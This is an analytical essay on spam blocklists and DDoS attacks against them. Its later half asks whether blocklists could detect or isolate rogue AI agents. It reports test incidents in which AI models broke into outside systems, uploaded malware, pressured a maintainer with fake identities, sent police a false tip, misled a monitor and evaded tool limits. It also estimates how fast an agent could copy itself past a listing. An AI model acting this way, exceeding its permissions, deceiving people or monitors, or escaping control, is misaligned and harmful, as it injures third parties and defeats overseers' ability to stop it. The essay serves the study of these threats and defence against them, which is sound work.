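
1. Members installed a small program in their browsers and used it to report spam.
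2. The company contacted the spammer, the website that the spam advertised and the website's internet provider. It asked them to remove its members' addresses from their mailing lists.
3. If that failed, the company wrote a script for the advertised website. Members' computers used the script to send the site opt-out requests, typing them into the order form if there was no other way to reach the seller.

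If a spammer sent one message to each of 500,000 members and all their computers responded within an hour, the advertised website would receive about 139 requests a second and would have to find its real orders among them.

Spammers called this a denial-of-service attack. Peter Swire, a law professor who advised the company, replied that each member sent one request for each spam message, as the US law on commercial email allowed. Anne Mitchell, who ran an institute on spam policy, thought members were breaking computer crime laws by putting opt-out requests into order forms. Swire's argument is sound for a single member, but the company relied on the combined volume of requests. It already offered spammers a free tool for removing all its members from their lists, so half a million separate requests were needed only as pressure.

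Eran Reshef, the company's chief executive, said that six of the ten largest spam operations had agreed to use the tool. Nobody outside the company seems to have confirmed this, but the other spammers' reaction suggests Blue Frog was hurting them.

The tool also let spammers identify members. If a spammer entered a million addresses and got 990,000 back, the missing 10,000 belonged to members. Singel thinks the attackers probably used this method, although the Israeli press reported that hackers had stolen part of the company's database. *Security company loses spat with spammers* (2006) reproduces one of the threats members received, that their spam would increase 10 to 20 times unless they removed Blue Frog.

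### How the damage spread

On 2 May 2006 a spammer known as PharmaMaster began flooding Blue Security's servers, which were at five hosting companies. Reshef said somebody at a large internet provider had helped PharmaMaster make the company's website unreachable from outside Israel. Blue Security pointed the website's address at its blog, which Six Apart hosted, to tell members what was happening. PharmaMaster then attacked the blog.

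Two experts criticised this decision in Vijayan (2006), *Antispam firm says it was victim of sophisticated attack*. Todd Underwood of the monitoring company Renesys said traffic data showed that the website had been under attack for at least two days before Blue Security redirected it. He also doubted that a spammer could get someone to change a large provider's routes unnoticed. John Levine, then chairman of a research group on spam, called the redirection irresponsible. Blue Security denied knowing that it was sending an attack to Six Apart.

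| Company | What it did for Blue Security | Who else suffered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five hosting companies | Ran the servers behind Blue Frog | Some of their other customers |
| Tucows | Provided DNS | Hundreds of thousands of websites and mail servers |
| Six Apart | Hosted the blog | Thousands of other blogs |
| UltraDNS | Provided DNS to Prolexic, which protected the website | About 2,000 businesses that used Prolexic |

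Blue Security closed the service on 17 May, 15 days after the flood began. *Spammers Win One* (Schneier, 2006) quotes a statement in which Reshef wrote that the company could not take responsibility for "an ever-escalating cyber war". The attack on UltraDNS came after Blue Security had announced its surrender. The spammer had nothing more to win from the company, and may have wanted to discourage imitators. The attack used DNS amplification, as attackers later did against Spamhaus, and reached 4 to 5 Gbps. The figure of 2,000 businesses in *Blue Security Kicked While It's Down* (Krebs, 2006) is an early estimate, which Krebs got from Prolexic's founder on the same day.

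### Retaliation compared with refusal

Blue Security sent traffic to other people's websites instead of helping networks refuse it, as a blocklist does. A mistake could overload an innocent business's website. A spammer could have caused this deliberately by advertising a competitor, so the company had people check each site before acting.

Blue Frog also depended more on central servers than blocklists do. Members' computers needed instructions from the company for each new website, so flooding a few servers stopped the whole campaign. A large mail provider with its own copy of a blocklist can keep filtering with slightly old data if the publisher goes offline for a day.

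The company's defeat does not show that opt-out requests were ineffective. Swire thought the approach could work if large internet providers or governments adopted it, because they could withstand an attack. But they would still send floods of requests to sites that spammers can move or misrepresent, and spammers could still flood bystanders in return.

### The end of SORBS

SORBS survived the attacks of 2003 and closed 21 years later for other reasons. Sullivan started it in 2001 to list mail servers that relayed messages for anyone. It changed hands twice, ending up with the email security company Proofpoint, which switched it off on 5 June 2024. heise online's *Blocked out* reports that Proofpoint cited only factors affecting the service's "sustainability". In her farewell message, *sorbs is gone* (2024), Sullivan thanked Proofpoint for keeping SORBS going for 13 years and wrote that she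 was losing her job.

Nothing suggests that a particular attack caused the closure. Years of attacks and complaints about wrong listings may have contributed, since heise online gives them as reasons for the earlier changes of owner. A free list needs staff and servers every year but earns nothing from most of its users, so an owner can tire of running it even if spammers never attack it.

Proofpoint closed SORBS more carefully than Jared had closed Osirusoft. It emptied the lists, so that mail servers still checking them would find no address listed and accept the mail. It also planned to keep the domain on dedicated servers. Spammers had reportedly tried to get hold of the domain, and a new owner could have made competitors, or everyone, appear listed to any mail server still checking SORBS.

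### What the survivors had

| Service | Who ran it | Where it ran | Result of the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Osirusoft | One business owner | The owner's company network | Closed in 2003 |
| Monkeys.com | One volunteer | The volunteer's home | Closed in 2003 |
| Compu-Net | A small internet provider | The provider's own network | Closed in 2003, before a flood |
| Blue Security | A company with outside investors | Five hosting companies | Closed in 2006 |
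| SpamCop | A small business that sold anti-spam software | A paid content delivery network | Survived in 2003 |
| Spamhaus | A non-profit organisation | Many DNS servers, with Cloudflare protecting the website in 2013 | Survived in 2003 and 2013 |

Modest amounts of money helped services survive attacks. SpamCop's president, Julian Haight, expected to pay about $30,000 in 2003 for a delivery network that could absorb them. A business could afford that, but a volunteer running a free list probably could not. Blue Security shut down despite having investors, partly because the companies that hosted it had many other customers to protect.

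Attacks on blocklists also hurt others on the same network. One victim in 2003 told Tech Monitor that its upstream provider had cut it off because the flood was hurting other clients. Jared and Compu-Net were under similar pressure because each had a business on the same network as the list. Jared wrote that he had to preserve his business and get people off the company's network. Spamhaus's main work was its blocklists, so it had no unrelated customers to protect by closing them.

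Donated capacity also helped. Volunteers hosted copies of the SPEWS data, which kept it available after Osirusoft closed. Guilmette, by contrast, had asked the backbone networks for help and got none.

Anonymity kept attackers from finding the people who compiled SPEWS, but it did not protect the people who distributed it. Jared's name and network were public, and a company called Pallorium also sued him. Spamhaus, whose founder was well known, could afford years of litigation against e360. A lawsuit on that scale might well have shut down a list run by one person.

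These are only a few cases. But Spamhaus withstood far more traffic in 2013 than the services that closed had faced, so attack size does not explain which ones survived.

### Attacks a hundred times larger

| Date | Target | Reported peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2003 | Osirusoft | 1 Gbps |
| May 2006 | UltraDNS | 4–5 Gbps |
| March 2013 | Spamhaus and the networks carrying its traffic | 300 Gbps |
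| May 2025 | A target protected by Cloudflare | 7,300 Gbps |
| November 2025 | A target protected by Cloudflare | 31,400 Gbps |

The November 2025 attack was about 105 times as large as the one in 2013. It lasted 35 seconds and came from Aisuru/Kimwolf, a botnet that included hijacked Android TV boxes (Paganini, 2026, *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped by Cloudflare*). Cloudflare's threat reports for the first nine months of 2026 do not include a larger attack.

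Attacks above 1 terabit per second (1,000 Gbps), more than three times the size of the 2013 attack, are now common. Cloudflare stopped 805 of them between April and June, and 251 in the following three months (Cloudflare, 2026). It suggests that police action against four large botnets may explain the fall, but that action took place early in the year, and the number of these attacks rose sixfold before it fell.

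Most attacks are far smaller. Of the 18.2 million that Cloudflare stopped between July and September, 98% were below 1 Gbps. The other 2%, about 364,000 attacks, were at least as large as the one on Osirusoft. Cloudflare sells protection, so it has an interest in making the threat look serious, but its estimate that 0.1 Gbps can overwhelm an ordinary server fits what happened in 2003.

Protection has improved at least as much. Cloudflare had 23 data centres in 2013 and now has equipment in more than 330 cities, with a total capacity of 500 terabits per second. The record attack would have used about 6% of that capacity. Cloudflare's free plans include protection with no traffic limit, so a volunteer like Guilmette could now keep a website online at no cost. The system responds automatically, which is essential because an attack can end before anyone reads the alert.

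A blocklist publisher's DNS servers need their own protection, because the list can become unavailable even while the website stays online. A 35-second interruption would let through a little extra spam at worst, but one attack in August 2026 lasted almost 50 hours. A longer attack could do more damage to a small list with two or three servers than to Spamhaus, which has more than 80.

### One large list or many small ones

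Spammers have more reason to attack a list when more networks follow it. One anti-spam developer thought this explained the timing of the 2003 attacks, because the lists had become accurate enough to hurt spammers. But a list that wrongly blocks many people also makes enemies, so an attack doesn't prove that a list is accurate.

The closures left mail administrators with fewer lists to choose from, and the large publishers that remain are much harder to knock offline. Suppose ten small lists each serve a tenth of all users, and each has a 20% chance of closing in a given year. On average, 20% of users lose their list that year, but most can switch to another. If one well-defended list serves everyone and has a 2% chance of closing, the average loss is 2%, but a closure leaves every user unprotected, with no other list to switch to.

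The single list is also a more valuable target. Closing one of the ten small lists gives a spammer easier access to a tenth of the mailboxes, while closing the large one would give easier access to all of them. False answers would be even worse than a closure, because much of the world's legitimate mail could bounce if Spamhaus's servers ever marked every address as listed, until administrators noticed and turned the list off. Osirusoft stopped mail only at the servers that relied on it, but Spamhaus says billions of people depend on its data.

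## Whether blocklists would notice a network hosting rogue AI agents

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts on the internet with no person or organisation in control of it. It has to run on a computer, so some network has to host it, perhaps unknowingly. Blocklist publishers would probably list a network whose agents sent a lot of spam, but they could easily miss one whose agents behaved like ordinary paying customers. In both cases, they would probably not know that an AI was involved.

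### Visible and invisible activity

Suppose the spammer at 192.0.2.99 has left and a rogue agent now runs on the server. Whether a blocklist publisher learns of the agent depends on what the agent sends and who receives it.

| Activity | Who could record it | Likely to cause a listing? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sending bulk spam | Spam traps and mail servers | Yes, usually quickly |
| Scanning much of the internet | Network telescopes and honeypots | Yes, on some lists |
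| Controlling malware on other machines | Analysts who capture the malware | Yes, once somebody has a sample |
| Breaking into a few chosen systems | The victims | Only if a victim notices and reports it |
| Deceiving people through fake accounts | Those people and the platform they use | Rarely |
| Renting servers, calling online services, doing paid work | The companies on the other side of the deal | No |

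Fake accounts rarely lead to a listing because the person who receives a message on a platform doesn't see the sender's IP address. Only the platform can connect the account to that address, and it will usually just close the account.

An agent that rents servers, pays for online services and earns money by programming produces much the same traffic as a small software company. Most of this traffic is encrypted, and nobody who receives it has a reason to complain. Blocklist publishers list addresses for causing or supporting abuse, so they should not list such an agent's addresses. Blocklists are therefore a poor way to find rogue agents before they do harm.

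An agent that does paid work may also send spam, which can get its address listed. But the listing would reveal nothing about a quieter agent on the next server.

### A simple model of detection

Suppose a host's customers cause λ abusive events a day, and sensors record a fraction *p* of them. The sensors then record *p*λ events a day on average, so the average time between sightings is 1/(*p*λ) days. If a publisher wants *k* sightings before it lists anything, the expected wait is:

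*k* / (*p*λ) days

The figures below come from an invented example in which sensors record one event in a thousand (*p* = 0.001) and the publisher wants ten sightings (*k* = 10).

| Abusive events a day | Sightings a day | Expected wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1 day |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10 days |
| 100 | 0.1 | 100 days |
| 1 | 0.001 | 10,000 days, or about 27 years |

The first row could represent a spammer sending 10,000 messages a day, and the last a host whose agents try to break into one system a day. Ten times as many sensors would cut the 27-year wait to 2.7 years. If the publisher also listed addresses after a single sighting, the wait would fall to 100 days, but many addresses would be listed by mistake.

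*p* varies with the type of abuse. It is much higher for spam sent to millions of addresses than for an attack on one company, where it depends on whether the victim notices and tells anyone. For botnet controllers, *k* can be as low as one, because a single malware sample may reveal the server's address. For an agent that does only paid work, λ is zero, so the wait never ends.

In the model, a network may also be easier to notice than a single agent. If a host has 1,000 agents that each cause one abusive event a day, sensors should record ten events within ten days, whereas a single agent would take 27 years to reach ten. But ten sightings from ten different addresses could equally come from ten hacked servers at an honest host, so the publisher would have to notice that the number was high for a host of that size. This is possible for a small network full of agents, but not if the same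 agents were scattered among hundreds of ordinary hosts, as MaxiDed's customers were.

Spamhaus says it analyses 7.5 million IP addresses a day, about one for every 570 possible IPv4 addresses, so it doesn't look at most of the internet's addresses on a given day. This ratio is not an estimate of *p*, because many of the other addresses are idle or do nothing that would interest Spamhaus.

### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

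In 2026 at least three AI companies and a government institute disclosed that AI models had attacked or misused real systems during tests. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). None of these models was a rogue agent in the sense used here, because an organisation was running each one and could switch it off. But the incidents show who notices when an AI system misbehaves online and how long it takes. The table covers the incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

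| What happened | When | Who noticed, and when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January | Anthropic, in August |
| Three Claude models broke into three organisations | From April | Anthropic, on 24 July |
| OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face, within days |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police a false murder tip | 18 July | Anthropic, on 28 September |
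| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol targeted real people and organisations | 25–28 July | The institute testing them, on 28 July |

Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, detected a break-in through its own monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes many thousands of actions from a "swarm of short-lived sandboxes", which are isolated computing environments. The agents controlled the attack through public online services. An IP blocklist would have been of little use because the sandboxes soon disappeared and the public services had many innocent users.

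The security company Elastic says its existing detection rules cover the kinds of behaviour seen in this attack. Those rules work inside a customer's systems, where they can detect a program that starts running unexpected commands or collecting passwords. A spam trap or network telescope elsewhere on the internet would not record that behaviour.

After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into three organisations with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed, even though Claude had obtained passwords and access to a database at one of them. They therefore had nothing to report to a blocklist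 publisher.

In one of these incidents, a model scanned about 9,000 targets. If it had chosen IPv4 addresses at random, a telescope as large as the one Li and colleagues used, which covers about one address in 256, would have recorded roughly 35 of the probes. Li and colleagues would have counted the model as a scanner only if at least 25 of those probes had arrived on the same port within five minutes. But the model was looking for a system to break into, so it may well have chosen working websites, and the telescope would then have recorded nothing.

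Many listings would also have come after the attack had ended. Anthropic later wrote that each run involved in the break-ins took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, while scanner feeds typically have delays of one to three days.

Automatic defences partly worked in another of the incidents. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI does not accept accounts from certain email providers, which delayed the model until it found one that PyPI had not blocked. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it.

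The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the maintainer refused. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its systems through the Tor anonymity network and stopped all the runs within an hour.

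AISI noticed because it hosted the agents and could monitor everything they sent. Any hosting company can monitor outgoing traffic the same way, but a bulletproof host doesn't want to, and an ordinary host might see nothing wrong with a customer using Tor.

Anthropic had instructed Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, falsely claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive but had not ruled out submitting forms (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

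Anthropic found Claude's false tip in its own test logs 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police told reporters they knew nothing about it until Anthropic notified them on 7 October, Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam.

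The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to evade the limits of its web-browsing tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. Only the software exploit resembles anything a honeypot records, and a honeypot would have recorded it only if Claude had happened to attack one.

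In all these cases, the victim, the platform or the organisation running the model noticed the problem before any blocklist publisher did. A handful of break-ins and one web form are far below the volume of abuse that the publishers' sensors are designed to catch, so the publishers would probably also miss a rogue agent that behaved like these models.

It would also be harder to find than these models were, because Anthropic discovered most of its incidents by reading complete records of what its models had done. Nobody outside a rogue agent's host would have such records, and the host might never look at them. Even with the records, detection was slow:

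- Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts, and did so after the tests had finished, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
- Its first large search missed the January break-in. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access.
- One type of monitor that Anthropic tested would have missed the PyPI attack, because the model's written reasoning persuaded the monitor that the attack was only a simulation.
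- A team at OpenAI saw models reaching the internet from a closed test environment in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the tests, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports.

The table also includes only incidents that somebody found, so the real delays may be longer than those listed.

### Recognising an AI behind the abuse

If the agent at 192.0.2.99 did send enough spam, Spamhaus would list the address, but the code it returns to mail servers would not show whether a person, a simple script or an AI agent sent the messages. That code is enough for a mail administrator who wants less spam, but someone looking for rogue agents could not use it to tell this listing from millions of others.

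The police website correctly marked the Philadelphia tip as spam, but the spam label did not show the police that an AI had written it.

Hugging Face recognised that its attacker was an AI agent. It had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, which appeared to come from a tool built for AI-driven security research. But it could not tell whose model was responsible, and OpenAI identified its own models on 21 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI found out when its staff asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen login credentials that the models had misused, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them.

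Blocklist publishers mostly have much less detailed evidence, such as a message in a spam trap or a record that one address connected to another. To justify a separate category for AI agents, they would need something more:

- **Logs of an attacker's commands.** An AI agent may respond to an unexpected error by trying something new, where a simple script would stop or repeat itself. A skilled person would also try something new, especially with an AI assistant.
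- **Reactions to planted text.** A honeypot can display a written instruction that a simple script would ignore but a language model might follow. This works only if the agent visits the honeypot and takes the bait.
- **Records from the host or the AI's developer.** These would be the best evidence, but publishers rarely see them unless police seize them, as they did MaxiDed's.

The first two kinds of evidence can suggest that an AI is involved, but not that it is rogue. An agent that a criminal directs can produce the same traffic as an agent that nobody directs. To tell them apart, investigators would need to know who pays for the server and who, if anyone, gives the agent its instructions.

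If rogue agents were rare, even a fairly accurate test for them would mostly flag other sources. Suppose that 100 of a million automated sources are rogue agents, and that a test correctly flags 90% of them but also flags 1% of the others. It would flag 90 rogue agents and 9,999 other sources, so fewer than 1% of the flagged sources would be rogue agents. The test might help an investigator decide where to look first, but a blocklist publisher could not use it to list addresses automatically.

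Spamhaus sorts its lists by what an address does, such as sending spam or controlling a botnet. Two 2026 reports in its *Resource Hub*, one on botnets and one on domain reputation, follow the same approach. Some companies that protect websites from automated traffic already treat AI as a separate category. One of them, Thales, reports that AI-driven bot attacks increased 12.5-fold in 2025, according to Irish Tech News. That figure depends heavily on how Thales decides that an attack is AI-driven, and the company sells protection against these attacks.

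### Lawful agents and signed identities

An AI category would also have to exclude the many agents that do nothing wrong. People use them to search the web, compare prices and fill in forms, and AI companies run crawlers that collect web pages. DataDome, another company that protects websites, says agents make billions of requests a month.

A program normally gives a name, such as "PerplexityBot", in each web request, and any other program can give the same name. DataDome told IT Brief that it had recorded 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name of a Meta agent and 7.9 million that falsely used the name of an OpenAI agent. PerplexityBot had the highest rate of impersonation, at nearly 2.4% of requests under its name. By this count, the names are usually genuine, but a website cannot rely on them to keep out anyone dishonest.

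Web Bot Auth, a scheme that engineers have been developing through the IETF, replaces the name with a digital signature:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It publishes one on its website and keeps the other secret.
2. The agent uses the secret key to sign each request. The signature covers the address of the website it is visiting and expires after a set time, which makes it hard for someone else to copy and reuse.
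3. The website fetches the published key and checks the signature.

A valid signature shows that the request came from someone with the operator's secret key, but like correct reverse DNS records, it does not show that the sender is honest. A missing signature proves little, because people's browsers and most older programs don't sign their requests.

Signatures would be most useful for lawful agents that make mistakes. If Claude Haiku 4.5 had signed its request to the Philadelphia police website, and the website had stored the signature with the tip, the police could have traced the tip to Anthropic in July. But the tip was in the spam folder, so they would still have needed a reason to look at it.

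Request signing would help detect rogue agents indirectly. If most lawful agents signed their requests, websites and blocklist publishers could set the signed requests aside and concentrate on the remaining automated traffic. That traffic would still include ordinary scanners, criminals' tools and lawful programs whose owners had not adopted the scheme.

Signatures also don't settle what a lawful agent may do. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to read websites whose owners had disallowed its crawler. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had attributed another company's traffic to it, and that fetching a page to answer a user's question is different from crawling. A publisher that listed AI agents for misconduct would have to decide such disputes over who sent the requests and which rules applied, and the companies it listed could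 afford to sue.

A publisher could avoid most of these disputes by copying Spamhaus's PBL, where internet providers can list their own home broadband ranges without admitting to any abuse. AI companies and cloud providers could likewise list the ranges their agents use, and each website could decide whether to accept visits from them. Such a list would help websites manage lawful agents, but it would not include rogue agents unless they happened to share a listed range, because nobody would be responsible for listing them.

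## Whether a listing could contain rogue AI agents once found

Suppose police seize a bulletproof host's records and learn that rogue AI agents are running on its servers in 192.0.2.0/24. They give the evidence to Spamhaus, which adds that address block to its DROP list. Networks that use the list then stop exchanging traffic with the agents, but by then the agents may have copied themselves to another network.

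To copy itself, an agent has to move its instructions, the software that lets its model run commands, and the model's weights (a very large file of numbers learned in training). It also needs another computer powerful enough to run the model.

### The first day of a listing

This timetable assumes that Spamhaus takes four hours to reach a decision:

| Hour | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Spamhaus receives the police evidence |
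| 4 | A researcher has checked it, and Spamhaus publishes the listing and emails the host |
| 5 | The last of the networks that download DROP every hour have the new entry |
| 28 | The last of the networks that download it once a day have it |

Only the download intervals come from Spamhaus, and the four hours are a guess. In its *FAQs*, Spamhaus forbids automated downloads less than an hour apart and warns that it may block anyone who downloads the list too often. Subscribers to its BGP feed should get the entry sooner. In the fake NTT network case, Spamhaus sent its first notices three days after the stolen blocks began to reappear.

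Spamhaus can list this block only because a bulletproof host controls it, since DROP has no category for AI agents.

From hour 5, an agent gets no answer from networks that update their copy of the DROP file hourly. It can still reach every network that doesn't filter. It can also find out about the listing, since the file is public and the host has received an email.

### Three conditions for isolation

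The listing would isolate the agents only if:

- they were all in a few prefixes that Spamhaus was willing to list;
- enough networks filtered on the list, including the carriers that connect the host;
- moving cost the agents more than staying.

The little available evidence suggests that agents would spread out. In the Hugging Face break-in, the system controlling the agents kept moving between public services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. The security company Rescana found no IP addresses in Hugging Face's public disclosures, so blocklist users had none to load. But those agents belonged to OpenAI, which could switch them off. Nobody has publicly documented a population of rogue agents, so how they would distribute themselves is unknown.

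Hardware needs might keep rogue AI agents concentrated in fewer places. A capable model needs a server with powerful graphics processors (GPUs), and only a small share of the servers reachable over the internet have them. An agent could avoid needing such a server by using a commercial model online, but then the company that runs the model could cut it off.

A listing could contain rogue agents only if almost all the networks they contact filtered on DROP. Suppose an agent tries 20 unrelated networks, and each has a 90% chance of filtering. The chance that all 20 block it is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the agent would reach at least one network about 88% of the time. Even if each network had a 99% chance of filtering, the agent would reach at least one about 18% of the time. The 1.9% that Li and colleagues measured in 2019 was a lower bound, but the true figure was probably far below 90%, and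 no later measurement seems to be public.

The host's transit providers could do far more. If all of them discarded traffic to and from 192.0.2.0/24, the agents could not use those addresses to reach anyone outside the host's network and its direct peers. A bulletproof host may have only a few transit providers, but it has presumably chosen ones that tolerate it. Oliver and colleagues found only three networks that appeared to refuse routes because of DROP.

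### The race between listing and moving

Copying 500 gigabytes of model weights means transferring 4,000 gigabits, since a byte is eight bits. At 1 gigabit per second, this takes 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes.

Suppose the agent starts copying when Spamhaus publishes the listing, and the destination network filters on DROP. The filter stops the copy if the network happens to download the new list before the copy finishes. For updates at random times, the chances are:

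| Size and speed | Copying time | Stopped by hourly updates | Stopped by daily updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 GB at 1 Gbps | 67 minutes | 100% | 4.6% |
| 119 GB at 1 Gbps | 16 minutes | 26% | 1.1% |
| 500 GB at 10 Gbps | 6.7 minutes | 11% | 0.5% |

If a network that uses DROP updates its list hourly, the most often Spamhaus allows, the update arrives seven minutes before the largest copy finishes. If the network updates daily, the agent nearly always escapes. At networks that don't use DROP, the listing has no effect on the copy.

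An agent that started at hour 0 could make three copies, one after another, before Spamhaus published the listing, and 25 by hour 28. If each copy also copied itself, 25 rounds would produce more than 33 million agents. There would not be enough suitable computers for that, so the limit would be how quickly the agents could find or rent new machines.

The agents' advantage looks larger still after 30 days, a period long enough for about 650 such copies in a row. Only 19% of the listed prefixes in Oliver and colleagues' study had disappeared from the routing data by then. DROP's pace suits bulletproof hosts because they tend to stay where they are.

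An agent that runs on a freely available model may not need to copy the weights from the listed network. Its successor can download the model from a public site, so only a small amount of software and instructions has to leave 192.0.2.0/24. The host can also lease another prefix and give the same servers new addresses, so the agents escape the listing without moving.

### Could an agent really move?

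In 2024, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published a "rogue replication" threat model that described agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct threat. At the time, this was mostly a prediction.

In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills an AI model needs to replicate itself. The tasks include passing a financial company's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that December, gives results for 11 of the evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. They were better at obtaining money and computers than at installing themselves and keeping their access. The institute thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no model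 try to replicate spontaneously.

Newer models are much better at the later stages. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working copy of an AI model there. Excluding refusals, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%, though it was installing a freely available model rather than itself.

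In another run, a small open model copied itself through a chain of rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Its three moves took 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, including the break-ins and installations, with no human help after the first instruction. DROP users who update daily typically couldn't have blocked the first machine before the model reached the fourth.

The experiment made moving easier for the agent than it would be in reality, because the researchers supplied weakly secured servers with suitable GPUs and told the agent where to find each one. Air and colleagues think that finding such servers on the open internet is probably the main obstacle. But an agent with money can rent a server instead of breaking into one. Air and colleagues put the rental price at $1 to $2 an hour for a machine that can run their smaller models, and $5 to $8 an hour for the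 largest one they ran.

At those prices, an agent that pays by the hour loses almost nothing by leaving. An agent that had paid in advance could lose more. The median MaxiDed customer lost six days' rent when a host shut down one of the riskiest servers early, which would come to $720 to $1,152 for the larger machine. That loss might keep an agent with very little money from moving. For most others, moving would probably be better than staying on a network that much of the internet refused to deal with.

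A frontier model that needs many specialised machines would be much harder to move. There seems to be no public count of bulletproof hosts that could run one, but the number is probably small. A listing is therefore most likely to contain agents that run on large models and have few other hosts to move to.

### Agents in a mainstream cloud

If 100 agents ran in a large cloud with 10 million addresses, blocking the whole cloud would also cut off 9,999,900 other addresses, or 99,999 for each agent, some of which would serve thousands of websites. Mail, payment systems and hospital records could become unavailable to people who had never heard of the cloud company. Very few networks would apply such a listing, and Spamhaus's terms rule it out.

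A publisher could list the 100 addresses individually on a different list. But a cloud customer can usually replace a server and its address within minutes, and the listing then affects the next customer who gets the old address.

The cloud provider can act much more precisely because it knows which account rents each server. Once it has an address and a time, it can:

1. disconnect the server from the network and save a copy of its disk as evidence;
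2. suspend the account and cancel the passwords and keys that let it start new servers;
3. search for other accounts with the same payment details, software or pattern of connections;
4. warn other providers that the agent has contacted.

Some companies are already building tools for this. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account, and block the credentials the agent needs. OpenAI's staff must pause suspicious activity by the company's own agents unless they identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes. That would be soon enough to interrupt the 67-minute copy, but not the 16-minute one.

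The third step on the provider's list is the hardest. A replicating agent transfers large files and uses GPUs heavily, but so do ordinary AI companies. If the provider misses one copy, that copy can start again elsewhere.

The provider may also be the model's developer. METR has more recently studied whether AI agents could start unauthorised operations inside AI companies, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the Hugging Face break-in mainly to a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Other networks could isolate such a model only by blocking its developer, which is far better placed to stop it.

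### What would keep running

Even if every network refused traffic from 192.0.2.0/24, the servers would still have power, so the agents on them could write software, analyse stolen data, try to crack passwords and communicate with one another. In Air and colleagues' experiment, each copy had its own model and needed nothing from outside to keep running. Only the host, the police or the electricity supplier could stop the computation directly.

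In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would work only with a valid licence. Such chips could stop the computation, but Axios notes that existing versions would need to be made harder to bypass, and countries would have to agree to put the mechanism in all cutting-edge chips.

If filtering is incomplete, the agents can also rent a cheap server on an unlisted network and relay their traffic through it, so the traffic appears to come from the relay's address. A residential proxy service would also work, and its addresses are even harder to block. A relay does not help if all the host's transit providers discard traffic for the prefix, because the agents then cannot reach the relay.

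Copying the 500-gigabyte model through a slow relay at 10 megabits per second would take more than four and a half days. But the agents' commands and messages are mostly short text, so the agents could still control other machines, deal with customers and move money. Partial isolation might therefore slow replication but do little to stop the agents' other activities.

Complete isolation could hurt rogue AI agents more over time. An agent that earns money online to pay for its hosting would lose its income, and a bulletproof host has no reason to keep a customer that stops paying.

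### RAND's global options

The alternatives look worse once agents have spread around the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, considered three last resorts against an AI that threatened human survival or the US government:

- **An electromagnetic pulse.** Nuclear explosions in space could damage electronics on the ground. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and other nuclear powers might mistake an attack on foreign territory for the start of a war. Buildings would also shield many computers.
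- **Shutting down the internet.** A government could try to make the large backbone networks withdraw their routes, disable the 13 root servers of the domain name system, or disconnect major exchanges and undersea cables. Many of the backbone networks are outside the United States, stored DNS records would last about a day, and private and satellite links would remain.
- **Sending other AI systems after it.** Specialised programs could hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computers. This is speculative, and people might lose control of those programs too.

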